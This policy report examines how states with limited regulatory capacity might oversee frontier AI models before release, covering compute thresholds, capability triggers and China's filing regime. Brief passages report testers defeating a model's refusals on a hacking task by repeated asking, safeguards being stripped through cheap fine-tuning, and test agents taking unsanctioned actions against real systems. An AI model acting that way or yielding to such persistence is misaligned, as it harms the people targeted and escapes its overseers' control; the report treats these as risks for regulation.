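# Designing pre-release oversight of frontier AI models in states with limited regulatory capacity

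## Frontier models, release and limited regulatory capacity

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available. The same model may write software, draft contracts, answer medical questions and operate other programs on a user's behalf, so no single use reveals all its dangers. Pre-release oversight means checking such a model before people outside the company that built it can use it. Most governments would struggle to do this because they have no frontier developer on their territory and few or no officials who could test a model. Their citizens, banks and startups still use these models.

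In this report, a developer is the company that trains a model. A deployer is an organisation that uses, or builds a product on, a model it did not train. A developer releases a model by making it available to outsiders, either as a service running on the developer's own computers or by publishing the weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. A gate is any rule or practice that holds back release until the developer has met some condition. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work.

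As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, have the strongest public models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts these three with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, and every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, within a range of four to fourteen. In 2025, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Israel.

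All other countries import frontier models, and some of them are very heavy users. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 63.4% in Singapore had used a generative AI product, compared with 47.8% in France. Use is lower in poorer countries but not negligible. *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), gives a figure of 15.4% for the Global South.

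### How a model reaches a country

The simplest route is a hosted service, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users reach the model through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends it requests). A second route is through a cloud company that resells access to the same model. The local customer's contract may then be with the reseller, and the developer may have no office, agent or direct customer in the country. Third, a local firm can build the model into its own product, such as a bank's chatbot or a tax assistant, and users may never learn whose model they are using. Fourth, anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it on a machine in the country or rented elsewhere.

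Each route in principle gives an official a point at which to ask questions, but much AI comes in without anyone deciding to admit it. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) draws on workshops and visits in eleven countries and territories. Its main finding is that officials make many of the most consequential choices about AI in procurement offices, vendor contracts and software update cycles, often with no guidance and no approval process. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), based on 26 national assessments, describes the same channels. Narayan (2026), in *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States 2.0*, adds that AI enters public systems through tools that officials and citizens already use, often without a formal decision to adopt it. For example, if a ministry's office software gains a built-in assistant in an update, no company has applied for approval,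 so a review process that depends on applications will miss it.

### Why some checks have to come before release

For most products, a regulator can act after release because it can order a recall, but published model weights cannot be recalled. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a developer who publishes weights can no longer monitor use, ban abusive customers, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

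The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, can switch it off. In June 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the top model on its index, Claude Fable 5, as unavailable. But withdrawal only limits future harm. On the day of release a dangerous ability becomes available to every customer at once, while defenders have to find and fix their weaknesses one at a time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 experiment that gives a sense of how quickly attacks can follow. Firefox's security fixes are public for a while before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

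Three dangers dominate discussion of frontier models. The first is cyberattack, because a capable model can find and exploit software flaws faster than the software's owners repair them. The second is that a model could give people without expertise the steps they are missing towards a biological or chemical weapon. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system takes actions nobody authorised and resists correction or shutdown. Early signs of loss of control have appeared in testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across ten evaluation runs, AISI recorded nineteen cases of agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

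A small state's pre-release oversight can stop a company from lawfully selling a model to its residents, or a ministry from buying one, but it cannot stop a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco from publishing weights to the whole world. An early look at a model, whether by the state or by someone else, can still give it warning. AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a hosted model shows an alarming new skill in January, a country should probably expect something similar as a free download by the summer, and has until then to patch its hospital and payment systems.

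Which models count as "frontier" also changes over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without becoming any less dangerous. This is one advantage of fixed criteria, such as the amount of computation used in training.

### Five shortages

Regulatory capacity has several parts, though people tend to speak of it as a single quantity that rich countries have more of. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, separates gaps in skills, institutions, infrastructure and financing. A slightly different division works better for pre-release oversight, because money cannot buy two of the things a reviewer needs: access to an unreleased model and a developer that responds to inquiries.

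The first need is skilled staff. Shareef, a former minister of state responsible for technology in the Maldives, writes in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that data-protection authorities in small island states have one to five technical employees, compared with hundreds in Europe. Training more people only partly helps. Officials in the Dominican Republic told Narayan's team that the staff they train frequently leave for better pay in private companies or international organisations.

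Money and computing power are the most visible shortages, but they may limit oversight less than they seem to, because testing a model costs far less than training one. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which no small state will match. By contrast, one of AISI's tests, in which a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, cost about $85 per run with a leading closed model, or $850 for ten runs. The expensive part is the simulated network, which experts had to build. A poor regulator could plausibly afford to run a good test designed by someone else long before it could afford to design its own.

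Regulators also depend on developers for access, because nobody outside the company has a model before release unless the company provides it. After release, a small state can buy access at the same price as everyone else, but it is then testing a model that has already been released. It cannot rely on published documentation either. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic details such as dataset size and training duration for several of their largest systems.

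Legal authority is the power to demand documents, delay a release or impose a fine. A state can have this power and still lack the people to use it. The European Union has a binding AI law, but *When the framework doesn't fit*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that many member states missed the deadline for appointing the authorities to enforce it, and that only 8 of 27 had named a single point of contact. Evaluators can also lack authority. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

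The last shortage is of bargaining power, meaning how much a developer would lose by ignoring the country. Shareef gives the example of a small state buying a national identity system. The state may have only two credible vendors to choose from, and its contract is "a rounding error to a global supplier".

Singapore and Trinidad and Tobago show how unevenly these shortages fall. Singapore shares the world lead with Switzerland in AI researchers and developers per head, at about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants in Stanford HAI's count. About 80% of its 150,000 public employees have used AI tools at work, according to GovInsider's *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI*. But its deputy prime minister concedes that the country cannot compete on the size of its models or data centres. Singaporean officials could presumably read a developer's technical file and rerun the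 tests in it, but they would still have to ask the developer for the model.

Trinidad and Tobago has a ministry with artificial intelligence in its title, but its national AI framework is still in development and several institutions share oversight. According to a companion note to UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), people there pointed to procurement, through which a government can write its conditions into contracts with technology vendors without waiting for a new law. This seems to conflict with Shareef's remark about rounding errors, but both are probably right about different companies. A local integrator or reseller that depends on government work has good reason to accept the conditions, while the developer two contracts upstream may never hear of them.

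### Three kinds of startup

Domestic companies complicate oversight because a rule aimed at a large foreign company can also apply to a local firm of six people. What such a firm does matters a good deal.

A few companies train models from scratch. The best known outside the two leading countries are Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, and Schwab and colleagues place even these below the frontier, based on estimates of the computation used in training. Such a company holds all the evidence a reviewer could want, from the training data to the early test results.

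The second kind takes an open-weight model and trains it further, say on court judgments or on a language that the large developers neglect. By UNDP's count, AI effectively supports fewer than 100 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, which leaves plenty of room for this work. The adapter knows what it changed but little about how the original model was developed. It can also do harm, accidentally or deliberately, because further training can weaken the original developer's safeguards.

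The third kind writes software around a foreign hosted model and pays for each request. It never sees the weights and cannot answer most questions about them. If a regulator asks it for the model's biological-weapons test results, it can only pass the question on to the model's provider.

In a country without a frontier developer, most startups almost certainly belong to the second and third kinds, though hard counts are scarce. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) puts three providers at roughly 88% of production API use among American enterprises. That suggests the hosted market is concentrated, but the figure doesn't cover small-country startups or firms that run downloaded weights on their own machines. The author also works for Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models.

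Some local AI is far from the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. A law intended for frontier models but worded to cover any "AI model" would subject that app to the same pre-release oversight as OpenAI's next release.

### Three ways for a review to fail

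A reviewer can miss a danger and clear a model that then helps someone break into a power company. If the model's weights are public, the mistake cannot be undone.

Pre-release review can also delay a model that was safe, and a country that builds no models can easily underrate the harm this does. Participants in the policy dialogue behind Wilton Park's *Harnessing AI* (2026) judged that for overstretched public services the risk of not adopting AI is comparable to the risk of deploying it. Delay may also add little safety. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in overall capability. At that pace, by the end of a six-month delay to a hosted model, residents can already download a roughly equivalent model that its developer does not monitor.

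The third failure is a review that is only a formality. The developer files a form and an official stamps it, but the agency lacks the skill or the legal power to refuse. Such a review delays release slightly and protects nobody. It can also do harm if banks and ministries treat the stamp as a reason to skip their own checks.

Fixing one of these failures tends to cause another. A strict deadline for decisions shortens the queue, but in an office with three reviewers it may reduce the review to a formality. Requiring more documents looks rigorous but produces files that nobody has time to read. The failures also differ in how easily a government can detect them. A missed danger may come to light when something breaks, and companies complain loudly about delay, but a review that exists only on paper can go unnoticed for years because its files are in order.

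## Deciding which models and companies the rules cover

An office with three reviewers has to decide which models and companies to review before it decides how to review them. Lawmakers define this group with a trigger, a fact about a model or company that brings it under the rules. The usual triggers are the computation used in training, measured capability, the company's revenue, the number of users, the field of use, and an authority's decision to name a particular model.

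Many countries have not specified which models and companies their rules cover. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, three-quarters of the binding instruments relevant to general-purpose AI do not define the term. Most of the existing definitions are in guidance and strategy papers, which are not binding.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose under the European Union's AI Act if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose.

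The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", and its developer has to assess and reduce that risk. This threshold was unchanged as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold also lose their exemption from some of the Act's paperwork.

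South Korea set its threshold for "high-performance AI" ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The Act and its accompanying decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Under the draft decree, a system also had to meet a further condition, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. In September 2025, the Korean science ministry believed that no model anywhere had reached 10²⁶ FLOP but expected some to do so soon, Asia Business Daily reported. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, also starts at 10²⁶ FLOP.

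Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because developers know early how much compute a model will use. They have to reserve chips and money before a large training run, so the EU can require them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, even if training is still under way. The notice gives the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explains how the developer calculated it. An official with no background in machine learning can compare that number with the threshold in the law.

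Checking the number is harder, because the developer supplies it. The usual outside estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The six comes from counting operations. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes two plus four. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction at a time, and for those N should be the smaller number.

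Take a dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This model stays below the threshold for the EU's presumption. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, but adding 30% to 6.3 × 10²⁴ gives only 8.2 × 10²⁴. A model reported at more than about 7.7 × 10²⁴, however, could exceed the threshold even if its developer followed the estimation rules.

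The developer can also calculate training compute from hardware records, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example, the Commission assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. On those assumptions, training the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 3.5 million chip-hours. A regulator could compare this figure with the developer's cloud bills if it had the power to ask for them.

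### When an adapted model counts as a new one

Suppose a startup downloads the same model and trains it further on 2 billion tokens of court judgments. This training takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹), or 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Because the model's size cancels out, the ratio of this compute to the original is 2 billion tokens divided by 15 trillion, or roughly 0.013%.

The AI Act has no test for when someone who modifies a model becomes its "provider", the party responsible for the developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold for the compute used in the modification, at one third of the compute used to train the original model.

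| | Training tokens | FLOP | Share of original | H100 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% | 3.5 million |
| Startup's adaptation | 2 billion | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.013% | about 470 |
| Adapter becomes provider above | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 1.2 million |

The startup would have to use 2,500 times as much data before it became the provider. Often an adapter cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, and the Commission then uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is a third of 10²⁵ for a model in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², for any other. Even the lower figure is about forty times the compute the startup used. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement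 on them.

Copying this rule would spare almost every local adapter the paperwork required of frontier developers. But compute is a poor guide to what an adapter changed. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may take very little data, and the compute used would be far below the one-third threshold. A country could separately forbid anyone to publish or sell a model after deliberately removing its safeguards, however little compute that took.

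When a local firm only builds software around a model from a developer outside the EU, the guidelines treat the developer as the provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU market. In that case the local firm becomes the provider. This rule makes sense for a market that developers want to enter. In a country with few customers, a developer might add the exclusion to its terms, leaving a six-person company responsible for a model whose inner workings it has never seen. A small state should probably omit the rule or tell the local firm to use another model.

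### How compute loses touch with danger

Developers can now gain a good deal of capability that the compute count doesn't reflect. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities with little compute. Under the Commission's counting rules, the developer counts the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded samples, but not the compute used to train the large model.

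Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, makes total computing harder to estimate, mainly for outsiders. The Commission generally wants developers to count all computing that adds to a model's capabilities, so this training belongs in the total. But the model may generate an enormous number of attempts, and an outsider who applies 6ND to the original training data will miss the computing used for them.

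The count excludes computing done when a model is used. A customer can get better results from the same weights by giving the model longer to reason or by running many copies on one problem. The European Commission accepts that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability, or scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.

A fixed compute threshold misses more capable models as training becomes more efficient, and it covers more models as training budgets grow, including some that are no longer near the frontier. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. If thirty arrived in a year and each took one reviewer a month, an office of three reviewers would have six person-months left for all its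 other work. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reviews but miss more of the efficient models, and lowering it would do the reverse.

France and Germany wanted the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models raised to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the Act tells it to do so when technology requires. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change.

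The Washington think tank ITIF argues in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that compute thresholds are blunt and that Korea should oversee how systems perform. The objection is reasonable, but overseeing performance requires people who can measure it. For a state without them, a compute threshold is an inexpensive way to decide which models deserve a closer look. The threshold becomes harmful if officials treat every model below it as safe.

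### Measured capability and designation

The EU's legal category is based on capability, and compute only creates a presumption that a model belongs in it. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue in its notification that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It must provide evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because it regards safeguards as part of managing the risk. If the Commission accepts the developer's case, the model leaves the category, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

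A small regulator could copy this burden of proof, since it leaves most of the work to the developer. It should be more careful about copying the comparison with "the most advanced models", because that standard changes as models improve. The developer of last year's leading model could ask to have it removed from the class even though it is no less dangerous than before. A test tied to a fixed ability, such as completing a particular simulated cyberattack, avoids this problem.

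A regulator needs test results to apply any capability trigger, and these can come from the developer, a safety institute or an independent laboratory. Results depend heavily on the tools a model has, the number of attempts it gets and the effort testers put into prompting it. A developer that hopes for a low score has no reason to put in that effort. Writing the necessary definitions also takes time. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission kept the review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

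Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, US officials designate "covered frontier models" through classified benchmarking of their capabilities, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues. The order sets up voluntary review and rules out mandatory licensing. Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training models to do well on them. But other countries cannot rerun the tests, and they may not even learn which models were designated unless the US government or the developer tells them.

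Regulators can also designate models that a numerical threshold misses. The European Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark results and number of users, and the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A developer can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

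A small authority could base a designation on evidence that others have published. If Britain's AI Security Institute reports that an open-weight model can carry out a serious cyberattack and rarely refuses to, an official elsewhere can name that model in a notice without repeating the experiment. But someone still has to read the reports, and a designation made after the weights are public comes too late to prevent release. Broad discretion also invites lobbying and favouritism, so the authority should have to publish its reasons.

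### Revenue and number of users

California's SB 53 classifies companies by training compute and revenue. Under the law as passed, a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces as it implements the law, which New York and Illinois have already used as a model.

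Company accounts can supply the revenue figure, although a private foreign company may not publish them. Revenue is a sensible way to decide which companies can afford a compliance department, but it doesn't measure danger. A well-funded laboratory can train a powerful model before it sells anything, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from them. A small state that uses revenue should count worldwide revenue, because local sales may be tiny or may appear in the books of a cloud reseller in another country.

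The number of users shows how many people a failure could affect. Under the EU's designation criteria, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Other countries would need to adjust that number, but scaling it by population would give a country of one million people a threshold of about 22 businesses, which one reseller could sign up in a week.

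The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed a way to measure "reach" for risks such as bias, which grow as more people use a model, even one far from the frontier. Developers know how many accounts they have, but not how many people use a bank's chatbot that runs on their model. Nobody reliably counts the users of downloaded weights. A new model has no users before release, so a threshold based on reach suits later checks better than pre-release review, except when a company replaces the model behind a service that is already popular.

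### Field of use

A law can also cover AI based on how people use it. The EU lists eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and education, and names particular uses within each. The rules for these uses will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Korea's fields for "high-impact AI" include energy, drinking water, healthcare, recruitment and loan screening. Baker Botts describes a formal procedure for confirming whether a system qualifies, which can involve an expert committee. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can meet both Korean triggers, in which case both sets of duties apply.

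Field of use is the easiest trigger for many small states to administer, because deployers know how they use a model and are often already known to an existing regulator. A central bank, for instance, already supervises the lenders that might screen loans with AI. Most of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have in effect chosen this trigger, since they impose duties mainly on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms.

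Defining coverage by the sector where AI is used works badly for the dangers particular to frontier models. Someone who uses a general-purpose model to attack a power company is unlikely to be registered as an energy-sector deployer. A narrow definition can also leave no services covered. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes high-impact AI as fully automated systems in critical sectors, and reports the government's view in January 2026 that no domestic service yet qualified.

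### Combining the triggers in a small office

The weaknesses of compute as a measure matter less if it is only the first filter. A small state could require a declaration from the developer of any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, then ask for capability test results and closely examine only the models whose dangerous capabilities exceed a fixed level. It could keep the power to apply the rules to models below the compute threshold, and leave sensitive uses to the regulators of banks, hospitals and utilities. Local companies that adapt a model would take on the developer's duties only above the one-third threshold.

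A small country could use another regulator's list even for its first filter. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting confidential business information. The country's law could cover any model from the day it appears on that list, so local officials would not have to estimate compute or argue with a developer about a borderline case.

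A country that uses the Commission's list to decide which models its rules cover is exposed to European politics. If France and Germany persuade the Commission to raise the threshold to help European companies, models will drop off the list in countries that had no say. A safer clause would keep a listed model covered until the local authority removes it. The authority would still need its own power to add models, because a developer that keeps its model out of Europe may never appear on the list.

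## Permission before release in China and India

The strictest pre-release requirement a state can choose is a permission gate, which bars developers from offering a model to the public until the authorities agree. China has had one since 2023 and had accepted 1,245 services by the end of October 2026. India announced one on 1 March 2024 and dropped it two weeks later.

### Who has to file in China

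The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

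The Measures require a security assessment for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", and its provider must file the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The trigger is influence over an audience, and the Measures contain no compute threshold. In practice, the requirements cover nearly every public chatbot and image generator, and perhaps some products for businesses.

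The text does not clearly require companies to wait for approval. It borrows its filing procedure from a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, which let companies file up to ten working days after launch. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, found from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 that the wait came from the CAC's practice. The CAC kept the old registration, which is largely a formality, and added a much harder process for large models. One lawyer said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

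Scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms only had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan observed that officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. For public products, the lawyers' accounts support Sheehan. According to a June 2026 article in Lawfare, unregistered models cannot legally operate in China. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* adds that the CAC may take down unfiled services and that app stores must check compliance before listing a product.

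### One application, step by step

A company in China that has trained a chatbot and wants to launch it usually starts with the ordinary algorithm registration. It then prepares a second file, which includes a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules its data labellers followed, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets out how to test the model. This national standard took effect on 1 November 2025. The company needs three banks of questions, from which testers draw a random sample.

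| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample for manual testing | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may produce harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third bank stops a company from passing with a model that declines every sensitive question. It must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, as well as gender and health. The company must update all three banks at least monthly and its list of at least 10,000 keywords weekly.

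The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". For each type of data, such as text or images, people then check at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

Once the file is ready, the company gives the provincial cyberspace office test accounts so that officials can question the chatbot before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had hired outside agencies to do this testing. Sources differ on whether the provincial office runs its own tests or only forwards the documents to the central CAC. If the chatbot's answers are unsatisfactory, the company trains the model further and tries again, sometimes several times.

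This means an application never fails outright. The CAC publishes the names of services that have completed filing but no list of refusals, so outsiders cannot count the companies that gave up or are still revising their models.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision. The process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. Help from officials may shorten it. Beijing's city government announced in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average wait there from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

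After launch, the company must display the model's name and filing number. The standard requires the company to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update, but it is less clear whether the authorities also review the model again. For September and October 2026, the CAC reported a change to the filing information of only one service, although developers release new versions frequently.

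### The numbers and the lighter route

A company that only calls an already filed model through an API can follow a shorter procedure and register its product with the local cyberspace office. The figures below combine Cui (2025) for 2023, Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* for 2024, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and, for 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

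| Period | New full filings | Total | New local registrations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 | – | – |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 105 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January–October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 | 520 | 955 |

Local registration, the lighter route, has overtaken full filing. In September and October 2026, 224 products registered locally and 133 completed a full filing. The compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that a local registration takes two to three months and a full filing three to six.

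In China, a company needs a full filing if it fine-tunes a model or runs one on its own machines, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, which sells compliance services. A startup that trains a downloaded model on court judgments would fall far below the EU's one-third threshold, but in China it would face the same procedure as the original developer. The rule covers adapters who remove a model's safeguards with little compute, but a small country that copied it would put most of its local adapters in the same queue as the frontier developers.

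### What the tests measure

The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. Another twelve cover commercial violations and harm to other people's rights, including privacy and health. The last two cover inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

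This list partly overlaps with what other countries mean by safety. It includes promotion of terrorism, for example, and a separate clause requires companies to check their models for backdoors. But the question banks do not test whether a model can break into a network, guide a novice through making a pathogen or evade its operator's control.

The pass marks would also be too lenient for such dangers. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks but not for instructions that could cause an epidemic. A 95% refusal rate also does not stop a persistent user. If each attempt at a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who tried fourteen times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real attempts are not independent, but a user can also rephrase the question, which probably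 helps.

A great advantage of content tests for a weak regulator is that they take little staff time. The three manual samples total 1,600 answers, which one person could read in about 27 hours at a minute each. An office of three could manage that for a modest number of models if someone had written good questions in the local languages. It could not use this method to assess a model's ability to attack a power grid. The part of China's system that is easiest to copy therefore does the least to address the dangers that most justify checking a frontier model before release.

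China's filing requirement also gives other countries little protection. The Measures apply to services for the mainland public, and overseas operations fall outside the filing system. Bit Wise suggests that companies may launch abroad first while they wait for a decision at home. A ministry elsewhere should not assume that a Chinese model has been through any state review. Even a filing number mostly shows that the model's mainland service passed a content test.

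### Frontier risks since 2025

Chinese policy has begun to address these other dangers. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, record that sixteen companies announced safety commitments around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. A Chinese counterpart to the foreign safety institutes followed weeks later. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework then gave developers and users more than 30 pieces of guidance, including how to return to an earlier version of a model. A revised Cybersecurity Law brought AI governance into statute on 1 January 2026.

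Chinese work on AI safety sped up in the second half of 2026. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark to address risks including data leaks and false answers. The September issues of *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) covered version 3.0 of the framework, a staged release of the open-weight model GLM-5.3, and a regulator's warning about loss of control and biological risks.

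So far these are mostly guidance, voluntary commitments and early work on measurement. The pass marks in the 2025 standard concern content. Companies' own practices are uneven. The essay *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that DeepSeek published the weights of its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing.

China may nonetheless be able to extend its release gate quickly. Hogue-Spears argues in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Beijing would need to add little to control a model with serious hacking abilities. That seems right about legal powers, since the CAC already gets early access and can keep a product off the market. In August 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considered the separate question of whether an agency that tests content can also assess hacking abilities. The agency could at least recruit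 from the organizations that helped draft the 2025 standard, which include the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, several universities, and developers such as Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek.

### What the gate did to Chinese companies

China's AI industry grew quickly under a rule requiring permission before release. Founders set up 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. Defenders of such rules can cite this growth, but critics can reply that the industry might have grown faster without the rule. Growth figures can't show who is right, because nobody can observe how the industry would have grown without it.

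Some effects clearly come from the rule itself. Companies have to write the question banks, maintain the keyword lists, retrain models that give unwelcome answers and wait for months. Officials see a product before the public does. The rule may also have pushed some developers towards business customers, because products sold to businesses are less likely to fall under it, though the evidence for this is weaker.

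The growth in filings is much weaker evidence. Filing is compulsory, so the count rises whenever more companies want to launch or officials work faster, regardless of how the rule affects innovation. The count also omits companies that gave up. In May 2024, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had completed filing. That share doesn't give a failure rate, because research institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have planned to launch them publicly.

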